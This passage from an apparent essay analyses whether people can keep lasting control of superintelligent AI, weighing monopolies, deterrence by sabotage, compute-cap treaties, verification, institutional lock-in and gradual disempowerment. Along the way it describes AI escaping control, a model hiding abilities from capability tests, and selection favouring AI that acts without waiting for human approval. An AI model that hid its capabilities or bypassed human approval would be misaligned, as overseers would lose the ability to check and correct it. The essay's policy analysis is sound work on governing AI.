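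The same reluctance could keep the first mover from acting. A commenter on Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) points out that the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from developing an atomic bomb, although that might have preserved the American monopoly. A company would also have to break the law to sabotage its competitors, and the commenter sees no sign that any laboratory plans such sabotage.

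A first mover that excluded everyone else would still have to control its own AI. In *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that whoever first develops superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all". By his definition, meaningful control requires the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks people would lose any contest with a superintelligence because it would be faster and better at strategy. Even a well-aligned one, he argues, would think too quickly and in too complex a way for people to direct it. He also expects competition to push developers to delegate more decisions to AI and neglect safety.

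Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences one week while the company goes through fifty. This is a convincing reason to think that people could not approve each decision a superintelligence makes. It is less convincing about shutdown, which takes only one order, although a company that opposed the order would have had a long time to prepare for it. The executive could also hire auditors who work at the company's speed. Developers are trying to do this by using AI to oversee AI, which works only if the auditors are trustworthy.

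He accepts that people might in theory keep control of a formally verified system if they expanded its abilities gradually and with extreme care. But developers would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities to build one, and that would be especially hard for a first mover trying to protect a lead of a few months.

### Several superintelligences under human control

Suppose that alignment works, nobody establishes a monopoly, and several governments or companies each have a superintelligence that follows their orders. Herd, who writes about alignment, argues that this would probably end in disaster:

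1. The first AI systems with general human-level abilities will probably follow their owners' orders, because that is easier to achieve than giving AI good values, and because people in charge like power.
2. If progress is fairly gradual, an early owner could stop the others only by risky or violent means, and may hesitate to use them.
3. AI capable of recursive self-improvement will therefore spread to more and more owners.
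4. Any owner could tell an AI to hide, build its own factories, make itself more intelligent and develop new weapons. The first to attack would probably win.
5. Somebody will eventually do this, and it is likely to be one of the worst owners, because more ethical people are slower to risk mass destruction.

Herd thinks a handful of superintelligences under a few governments could coexist for a while, "but not indefinitely", unless they found ways of cooperating that nobody has thought of yet.

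The more owners there are, the sooner peace is likely to end. If each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of launching a successful attack, peace has an even chance of lasting about 139 years with five owners, but only about seven years with 100.

The closest precedent is the nuclear standoff. Herd notes that the world has survived it so far with only nine nuclear states. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, but 77 years without a nuclear war is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a constant risk of up to about 4% a year. Nuclear deterrence also depends on the victim's ability to strike back, and a superintelligence might find a way to remove that ability before it attacked.

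One reply to Herd is that the argument contradicts itself, because if the first attack wins, a well-meaning first mover could also win and prevent everyone else from building AI. Herd agrees that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but originally expected well-meaning owners to hold back until somebody worse acted. After discussing the essay with its readers, Herd came to think that the first owners would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, because the alternative is so obviously dangerous.

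Another commenter suggests that owners could agree to share the enormous wealth that AI creates, so that each would have more to lose from a war. Herd thinks this could stabilise relations among a few owners and help them keep others out, but that it would not help once "teenagers and other malcontents" had such systems, because some of them would attack for irrational reasons. A third commenter expects human control to end peacefully, as people gradually give AI systems more autonomy until most of the important actors are AIs.

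Herd's fourth step is the most doubtful, because a hidden project would start with far fewer resources than everyone else combined. A project that began with 1% of their resources would never catch up if both sides doubled every year, but it would overtake them in less than seven years if it doubled every six months while they still took a year. The argument therefore works only if the hidden project grows faster than everyone else. An owner who ignored every law and safety rule might manage that, but would also have to hide factories, power stations and mines.

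### Deterring states from building superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other before anyone has a superintelligence. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should discourage every state from trying. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think the clearest case for sabotage would be a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human involvement.

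The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, rivals would disrupt a project before it succeeded, so they would not have to survive a first strike. The threat could work even if the victim never learned who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage feasible because frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories also have weak security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

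According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would be enough, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still slow such a state, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Rivals could also push it towards safer methods by threatening to attack only projects that use the riskiest ones.

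Timing is another problem. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits with better inspections.

Mowshowitz stresses that each state would have to take superintelligence seriously, expect its rivals to do so too, and expect them to act in time. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz also doubts that a few months of delay would achieve much, and expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors.

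Deterrence by sabotage would be difficult to sustain against a determined state. Suppose a project is six months from success and each successful attack sets it back by six months. To hold the project back for ten years, rivals would need 20 successful attacks in a row. If each attack has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 12%.

Sabotage could also lead to war. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States launched a war against Iran the following February. Whatever caused that war, the comparison gives little reason to expect that states could keep attacks on AI projects limited. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only "for some years", until states can replace it with a more stable system based on inspections.

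### Treaties that limit AI development

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments set hard caps on the computing power used to train AI and to run it. The first cap would limit how capable a system could become, and the second how fast it could operate. Developers would have to measure and report their computation, and chips would have built-in security features, like those in modern phones, to enforce the caps. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could enforce the rules through those companies. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

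MIRI researchers have drafted a full agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

- Nobody may train an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
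- Researchers may not work on methods that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

The training limit is slightly below the amount of computation used for some well-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If a country refused to comply, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its projects. Scher and colleagues insist on global enforcement because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An American–Chinese agreement that left out other countries might gain a couple of years.

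The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years and broadly agreed on how to align a superintelligence, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement might not survive that long. Even a mistaken suspicion of a secret project could end it, because leaders might then have to choose between keeping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

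*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a slowdown instead of a halt. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side could inspect the other's. Companies could keep training better models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

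Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in Axios' *First look* that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

*Plan A* assumes that the agreement will not last. Alexander thinks it has to achieve its main purpose within a decade or two, because agreements between rivals tend to collapse, hidden chips could eventually support a dangerous project, and better technology will make such projects easier to hide. A long delay would also leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. Scher and colleagues would rather be able to wait as long as alignment takes. In both cases, the treaty would gain time, but permanent control would depend on what people did with that time.

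### How a limit on computing power decays

A limit on training computation weakens as developers find more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, while Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate of three.

At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, ten years from now. The table shows how long training would take on one graphics card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second.

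| Years from now | Operations, falling threefold a year | Time on one card | Operations, falling sixfold a year | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 years | 10²⁶ | 32,000 years |
| 5 | 4 × 10²³ | 130 years | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 years |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 6 months | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5 hours |

The coalition could lower the limit every year, but it would then have to watch smaller and smaller computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that computing power gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so more people could afford a forbidden training run.

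An exemption for small groups of chips would also become less safe as algorithms improve. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 16 that anyone could keep under the MIRI draft would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. After two years of sixfold annual improvement in algorithms, the same chips could produce a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation models in about 50 days. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

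A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have missed many strong models even in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4% of that, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5%. Scher and colleagues suggest a much lower limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model.

The sixfold trend may not continue down to a single graphics card. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6, or 9% a year. At that rate, the 10²⁶ operations would fall only to about 4 × 10²⁵ in a decade. The true figure for small training runs probably lies between this and 1.7 × 10¹⁸, a range so wide that it would make a treaty hard to write.

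Another reason for doubt is that the resulting model would probably be too small to hold all the knowledge in a frontier model. By a common rule of thumb, 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations could train a model with 10 million parameters on 28 billion fragments of text. At two bytes each, those parameters would fill only about 20 megabytes. However, AI that automates research could speed up efficiency gains, and a completely different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

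A treaty could limit capability directly, as *Plan A* would, perhaps using a combined scale like the one Ho and colleagues developed. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit. But developers can measure a model's capability only after training it, and the model might hide some of its abilities. A secret project would not submit its model for testing.

Even if one card could train a dangerous model, Aguirre's cap on running AI would still limit how many copies could work on AI research, because running thousands of them would take many chips. The cap would weaken over time, though, because models are becoming cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, after adjusting for better hardware, the price of a fixed score on a difficult science test falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year for open models. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor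 of about 120,000 over ten years.

Research restrictions would slow the decay of all these limits. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Monitoring people is less reassuring when AI agents can do much of the research. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to take effect before AI could substantially automate its own development. After that point, they write, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. That point may be close, since AI already does so much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

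### Verifying a pause

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A company that paused alone would mostly change who was in the lead.

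Anthropic considers it harder to prevent others from building uncontrolled AI than to verify arms control. A training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, and the same kinds of chips have many legitimate uses. A developer that continued training in secret could take the lead.

Inspectors therefore have to find the chips and find out what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors search supply records, monitor electricity use and make surprise visits. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to tell whether somebody was training a new model or only running an existing one. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

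Finding nearly all the chips may not be enough to prevent a dangerous secret project. *Plan A* estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how much computing power such a project would need. If a country had a million H100 chips and hid 1.5% of them, the hidden chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months, about 25 times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. A rival's inspected project would be stronger, but the hidden project would not have to follow any safety rules.

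A commenter on Herd's essay proposes chips that stop working unless they regularly receive new codes from an international authority, which would make seizing them by force pointless. Herd doubts that this would stop a state that has the chips and skilled engineers. Herd also expects that chips already in use will be enough to build dangerous AI once algorithms improve.

Arms control offers a precedent for intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and let each other's inspectors check. Anthropic cites the treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that verification systems took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long.

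These agreements have a poor record of lasting. The missile treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. START and its successor, New START, limited long-range nuclear weapons for about three decades, with a short gap. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran about two years after it took effect. Better inspections would probably not have saved New START or the Iran agreement, because governments abandoned them for political reasons.

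An AI treaty with a 3% chance of collapse each year would have an even chance of lasting 23 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.1%. Its collapse might also be more dangerous than the end of a missile treaty. If chips and algorithms had improved in the meantime, the race would resume closer to superintelligence than where it stopped. Scher and colleagues note that a country could break out quickly if large stocks of chips still existed, whereas rebuilding the chip industry from nothing might take a decade or more. They would still keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

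### Defence without exclusion

People could also let others build whatever AI they like and use controlled AI to defend against the results. This would avoid both a monopoly and worldwide inspections. One of Herd's critics prefers a world in which many actors have advanced AI and defence is easier than attack. LeCun's hope that well-behaved AI systems would contain a bad one also depends on defence being easier than attack.

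Cybersecurity shows how AI can help defenders and what can limit that help. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a project to protect it. People now cannot repair flaws as fast as the model finds them, and an attacker with a similar model needs only one unrepaired flaw.

Scher and colleagues expect defence to fail for at least one technology. They say some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage until new protections are in place. Superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for. If each new technology had a 2% chance of being both catastrophic and impossible to defend against, the chance of at least one such technology among 35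 would be about 50%.

How well defence works may depend on how far ahead the defenders are. If the best-controlled AI is always much more capable than any uncontrolled one, it might develop vaccines, repair software and detect attacks in time. But its owners would have to keep that lead with every new generation of AI, which would give them a reason to build more capable systems before they know how to control them.

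Defenders would also have to look for threats before an attack. In Herd's scenario, the attacker builds factories underground or far from Earth and attacks only when victory is likely. To find such a project early, defenders would need to know where the world's advanced chips are and what people use them for. They would then have to decide whether to shut the project down before it had harmed anyone.

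## Keeping the controlling institutions alive and in charge

The inspectors, treaty coalitions and company oversight teams that might keep AI under control all depend on institutions, so permanent control needs institutions that last or that hand the work to equally capable replacements. People also have to stay in charge of these institutions, because an institution can survive for centuries while most of its members lose any say in it.

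### How long human institutions last

The Republic of Venice, Casper's example of the longest-lasting government, survived for about 1,100 years, but power within it changed hands. Puga and Trefler (2012), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, studied this using the names of 8,103 members of its parliament. In their account, long-distance trade at first enriched a broad group of merchants, who ended the practice of hereditary rule by the doge, the head of state, in 1032 and established a parliament in 1172. From 1297, a small group of extremely rich merchants made seats in parliament hereditary and shut others out of the most profitable trade. The republic lasted another 500 years, with most Venetians excluded from power.

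Written constitutions provide a larger sample. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They lasted 17 years on average. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% survived to age 50. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) counts 14 out of more than 900 that reached age 100, although many of the others were still too young to have done so.

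Elkins and colleagues see ambitious leaders as the main threat to constitutions, especially during a crisis. Brazil's 1934 constitution, for example, barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave the president more power. Constitutions that are easy to amend last longer, partly because a leader can change them without abolishing them. Elkins and colleagues estimate that an easily amended constitution has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for a rigid one. Norway's 1814 constitution has lasted through 316 amendments, which helped turn a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system.

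The risk that a constitution will be replaced falls as it ages, but far too slowly for it to last forever. According to *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the yearly risk falls by about a quarter between ages 15 and 50. For a constitution to have any chance of lasting forever, the risk would have to fall by more than 70% over that period and keep falling at least as steeply afterwards.

### The case that AI could preserve an institution for millions of years

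Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could make institutions far more durable. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They then make three assertions:

1. People could record their values and goals in great detail and keep that record intact for a very long time.
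2. With enough investment, people could build institutions run by AGI that would very probably pursue those goals competently and faithfully, until something outside stopped them or the goals themselves required them to stop.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

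A million years is about 900 times as long as the Republic of Venice lasted. Finnveden and colleagues claim that it is feasible for an institution to last that long, not that it is likely. They are confident about preserving information and fending off threats, but less confident about keeping AI faithful to its goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

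Finnveden and colleagues consider human history weak evidence against their claim, because AGI could remove the usual causes of collapse. A world government would have no foreign enemies like those that ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. AI systems that share the regime's goals would not turn against it as soldiers may, and software does not grow old and die as rulers do. However, they cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

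In their scheme, the founders would preserve minds as well as texts. A written law can't answer every question its drafters didn't foresee, but a preserved mind could think about new cases. It might be an emulation (a working computer copy of a particular person's brain) or an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start up fresh copies of this mind, which would have had little time to drift, tell them the facts and ask for a ruling. Several copies would hear the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions, in case the order affected their answers.

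Other AI systems would carry out the rulings. The institution would often reset them to a version it had thoroughly tested. If a system had to learn a lot on the job, copies that had learned less would supervise it and stop it from doing anything catastrophic. If studying a subject kept changing the systems' values, a cautious institution could prevent them from studying it. It could even halt philosophy and technological progress.

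The institution would also have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength or escaping into space to start one there. At the extreme, it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight computer chips that together had roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become much cheaper and think that far less surveillance would probably be enough.

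### Error correction and shared failures

Majority voting among copies can protect information. Suppose each copy of the founding values has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in a given year. At the end of the year, the institution compares the copies and resets them all to the majority version. With five copies, the values survive unless at least three copies become corrupt in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000.

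The table gives the half-life of the values for different numbers of copies.

| Copies | Half-life if copies fail independently | Half-life if there is also a 0.1% chance each year that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 years | 63 years |
| 3 | 2,300 years | 530 years |
| 5 | 70,000 years | 690 years |
| 11 | 1.6 billion years | 690 years |

Adding two copies makes loss through independent failures about 30 times less likely, but it doesn't protect against failures that affect every copy. If the risk of such a failure is 0.1% a year, having more than five copies barely helps. For the values to have a half-life of a million years, the institution would have to keep that risk below about one in 1.4 million a year. No human institution has existed long enough to demonstrate such reliability.

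Finnveden and colleagues accept that failures are not always independent. Storing copies in many places protects against earthquakes and other local disasters. It offers less protection against a cyberattack, and they are unsure whether a highly centralised world would be more vulnerable to one.

Copies of the same mind also share its weaknesses. If a misleading argument persuades one copy, it may persuade the others, and the majority vote would then confirm the mistake. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a protection against random drift. For systematic drift, they rely on testing, supervision and, if necessary, avoiding the subject that causes it. Minds with different designs would be less likely to share mistakes, but they might also disagree more often about what the founders wanted.

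Even perfect error correction would protect only what the founders stored. It would preserve their mistakes as accurately as everything else.

### Whether people could correct the guardian

If AI interprets an institution's rules, runs its administration and watches the population, the institution does not need human cooperation. This makes it stable, but it may also leave people unable to correct the AI or shut it down. They would then have lost control of the AI, even if it still followed rules that people once wrote.

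Norway's history shows why later correction matters. Its 1814 constitution barred Jews from entering the country and let only property owners and civil servants vote. It also said that no amendment could contradict its spirit. As Ginsburg and Melton recount, Norway admitted Jews from 1851 and gave all women over 25 the vote in 1913. If the constitution's drafters had left copies of their minds to decide what its spirit allowed, those copies might have blocked both changes because they saw later generations' moral views as the kind of drift they were there to prevent.

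Preserved founders could also change their minds if they heard good arguments. But the founders would have to be open to persuasion, and the institution would have to not treat every change of mind as corruption.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, it could prevent revolutions but still let the population change the system by voting. The guardian would then preserve a decision-making procedure, and each successor would have to accept the results, much as a corrigible AI must build only corrigible successors.

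This version comes closest to permanent human control, but somebody still has to decide whether a vote was fair. If the AI decides, it can reject any result by finding fault with the vote. If people decide, anyone who takes over the voting procedure also gains control of the AI, so the arrangement might last no longer than an ordinary constitution.

Dividing the decision among several bodies could reduce both dangers. Suppose five bodies vote independently, and each has a 10% chance of supporting a power grab and a 10% chance of opposing a needed correction. If all five must agree, a power grab succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, but 41% of needed corrections fail. If three votes are enough, each kind of mistake happens less than 1% of the time.

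These figures hold only if the five bodies make mistakes independently. If one party controls them all, or they all rely on the same AI for advice, a single failure could affect every vote.

### Permanent power in the wrong hands

Bad governments also end when foreign powers defeat them, when rulers die, or when soldiers refuse to obey. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. The danger of a coup or an uprising limits the worst abuses of power. A ruler with loyal AI police and soldiers would have much less to fear from either.

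A permanent regime could be built in stages. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a dominant group might first secure its power for a few decades, then use that time to extend it for centuries. The group might not intend permanent rule at first. If AGI greatly sped up wars and technological change, leaders might adopt strong measures just to get through their own lifetimes, and could then extend those measures with little extra effort. Opponents might not be able to tell when they were about to lose their last chance to object.

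If an open society has a 0.1% chance each year of falling under a regime that nobody can remove, it has an even chance of doing so within about 690 years. Some permanent rules could help prevent this. Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to prevent people from ever making bad values permanent. However, an institution powerful enough to enforce such rules forever would be extremely dangerous if the wrong people took it over.

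In such an institution, the rules about who may join and who may remove the leaders would have to be at least as secure as the rules about AI. A large and representative group of founders would not be enough. The Venetian merchants began to close their parliament to outsiders just 125 years after they established it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI seized power and no institution collapsed, a process they call gradual disempowerment. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well largely because they need human participation. Voting and consumer choice help too, but they also weaken as AI replaces people.

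When the paper was written, consumer spending made up about 70% of the American economy, and labour received about 60% of national income. Companies produce what people want because people earn money by working and spend it. If AI did most of the work, people would lose this income and could no longer gain much by going on strike. Companies that kept human review would also struggle against faster competitors that didn't.

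People might still live comfortably on investments or government payments, but a growing share of the economy could serve AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the extreme case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet their basic needs.

A similar change could happen in culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, so an ideology could keep spreading even after it destroyed its human followers.

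Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads through AI. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Accounts of it online and in newspapers became part of the training data for later AI models. Users then found that a few lines of text could make other companies' models behave like Sydney. This did little harm, but it showed that a pattern could persist partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

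Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and carry out policies. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI could free any government from this dependence by generating its revenue and running its police, army and administration. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them and to write and implement laws.

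Fixing one of these problems could make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and support people who had lost their jobs. Those people would then depend on the government at a time when it needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

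### Selection among AI systems

Competition could favour AI systems that escape human control even if few people want that outcome. As Kulveit and colleagues report, Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolution generally favours selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this could lead to human extinction.

Selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and those that bring in more money or power can become more common. An AI might spread this way because it gets more work done by not waiting for human approval, even if it doesn't want power.

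If such systems do 1% of all AI work at first, and the ratio of their work to that of other AI systems grows by 5% a year, they will do half of all AI work after about 94 years. If the ratio grows by 50% a year, this will take about 11 years.

Governments could remove the advantage through taxes, inspections or a requirement for human approval. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such rules cost, the harder companies will try to avoid them. A country that imposed them alone could also fall behind its rivals. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as a temporary measure.

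Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to think selection could stop. A dominant institution could correct copying errors and suppress any faction that started to gain an advantage. They also suggest that AI systems might become equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals, in which case competition would not favour one set of goals over another.

However, waiting for human approval takes time whatever an AI's goals are, so competition could still favor AIs that don't wait. A dominant institution could make everyone wait, but it would need the kind of power that could also make a bad regime permanent.

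### Resistance and reversibility

Loss of power is not always quiet or gradual. The British king no longer sets the taxes collected in his name, but earlier kings fought to keep such powers, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to remove many of them. If people began to lose power to AI, they might also notice and fight back.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also interpret new technologies, organise against them and change how others use them. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people might cause, perhaps before extremely advanced AI arrives, because they expect it.

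This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly. But resistance is most likely to work while the economy and the army still need people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken strikes and help governments predict and prevent protests. Conflict could also speed up the loss of control if each side gave its AI systems more authority to win.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates such risks as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that aligned AI might make better decisions than people, who are often selfish and incompetent, and that people could respond to problems as they appear.

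Deliberately handing decisions to AI might turn out well, but people keep control only if they can take those decisions back. They also need to be able to do this in order to respond to problems as they appear. A company can rehire staff a year after replacing them with AI, but after 30 years there may be nobody left who knows how to do the work.

Corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of human correction, helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to use it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. If every AI accepted correction, people could in principle reverse each step of their disempowerment. But a company may not want to slow down an AI that is outperforming its competitors, and a city may not dare to switch off AI that runs its hospitals and water supply.

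### Telling formal control from real control

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much popular culture it produces and how complex legislation becomes. These figures would show how much people rely on AI, but a society could rely heavily on AI and still control it. Checking whether human decisions still change what happens would give more direct evidence of control.

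| Area | What could remain in place | What would suggest that people had lost real control |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Directors approve every major decision | They also approve bad proposals that auditors have planted |
| Elections | Voters can change the government | Policy on AI stays the same whoever wins |
| Law | Legislators vote on every law | Officials cannot explain or apply the law without AI |
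| Security forces | Human commanders give the orders | They cannot switch off an AI without its cooperation |
| A permanent AI guardian | People have a legal right to amend its rules | The AI can block any amendment it opposes |

Directors who rarely reject an AI's proposals may still be in control, because the proposals may be good. Suppose 99% of them are good. A careful director would reject about 1%, but so would a director who rejected one in 100 at random. Auditors could tell the two apart by secretly adding 100 bad proposals. The careful director should reject most of them, while the director rejecting at random would reject about one.

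People could test shutdown in a similar way. A hospital or power company could regularly run without AI for a day and measure how well its staff coped. If the drills became too dangerous or expensive, that would be a warning that the staff could no longer use their power to switch the AI off.

An amendment procedure also needs testing in practice. Norwegians have amended their constitution in 67 years, and some of the amendments reduced the power of the officials and property owners who once dominated politics. People living under an AI guardian would need similar evidence that they could change its rules against its advice.

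## Ending the need for permanent control

Several writers argue that people don't have to keep control of AI forever. Some would keep it only until political institutions improve. Others would hand decisions to AI they judge trustworthy, live alongside AI under shared laws, or never build a general superintelligence. Under each proposal, human control no longer has to last forever, but something else may have to.

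### Control as a bridge

In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) accepted that solving AI control would only delay the need for global coordination, but thought it valuable anyway. His comment on Casper's essay, that aligned AI would give politics time to change, rests on the same idea. On this view, people alive today would have to keep control only long enough to build better institutions, rather than solve the problem for all time.

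Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, explains why the world would need those institutions even without rogue AI. Technology may eventually let one person easily destroy the world with no more than an equal share of humanity's resources. Controlling AI would not remove that danger, because some owners might use it to build the necessary weapons.

If human control is only a bridge, it doesn't have to last forever, but institutions must become ready before a catastrophe happens. Suppose they are not ready when advanced AI arrives. In each later decade, there is a chance g that they become ready and a chance h that some new technology causes an irreversible catastrophe first. The chance that they become ready in time is g / (g + h). If g and h are both 10%, this is one half. If g is only 2% and h is still 10%, it is one in six.

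Aligned AI could raise both g and h. It might help inspectors verify treaties, but also help people design weapons. If it doubled both rates, the world would reach reform or destruction sooner, with the same odds. To improve the odds, AI has to speed up reform by a larger factor than it speeds up destruction.

Competition from uncontrolled AI could also shorten the period of temporary human control. A controlled AI may have to wait while people settle difficult questions, such as how it can safely improve itself, but an uncontrolled AI wouldn't. Reforming institutions before anyone builds advanced AI would not avoid this problem, because a police force that reliably stops human criminals might fail against something far more capable than any human.

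A bridge makes the immediate task much easier, because control has to last for only a limited number of generations. Afterward, though, the reformed institutions would have to keep the world safe indefinitely, and few human institutions have lasted even a few centuries. Christiano's proposal therefore replaces the need to control AI forever with the need to govern the world safely forever. That may be an improvement, since societies have recovered from many political failures.

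### Handing decisions to AI

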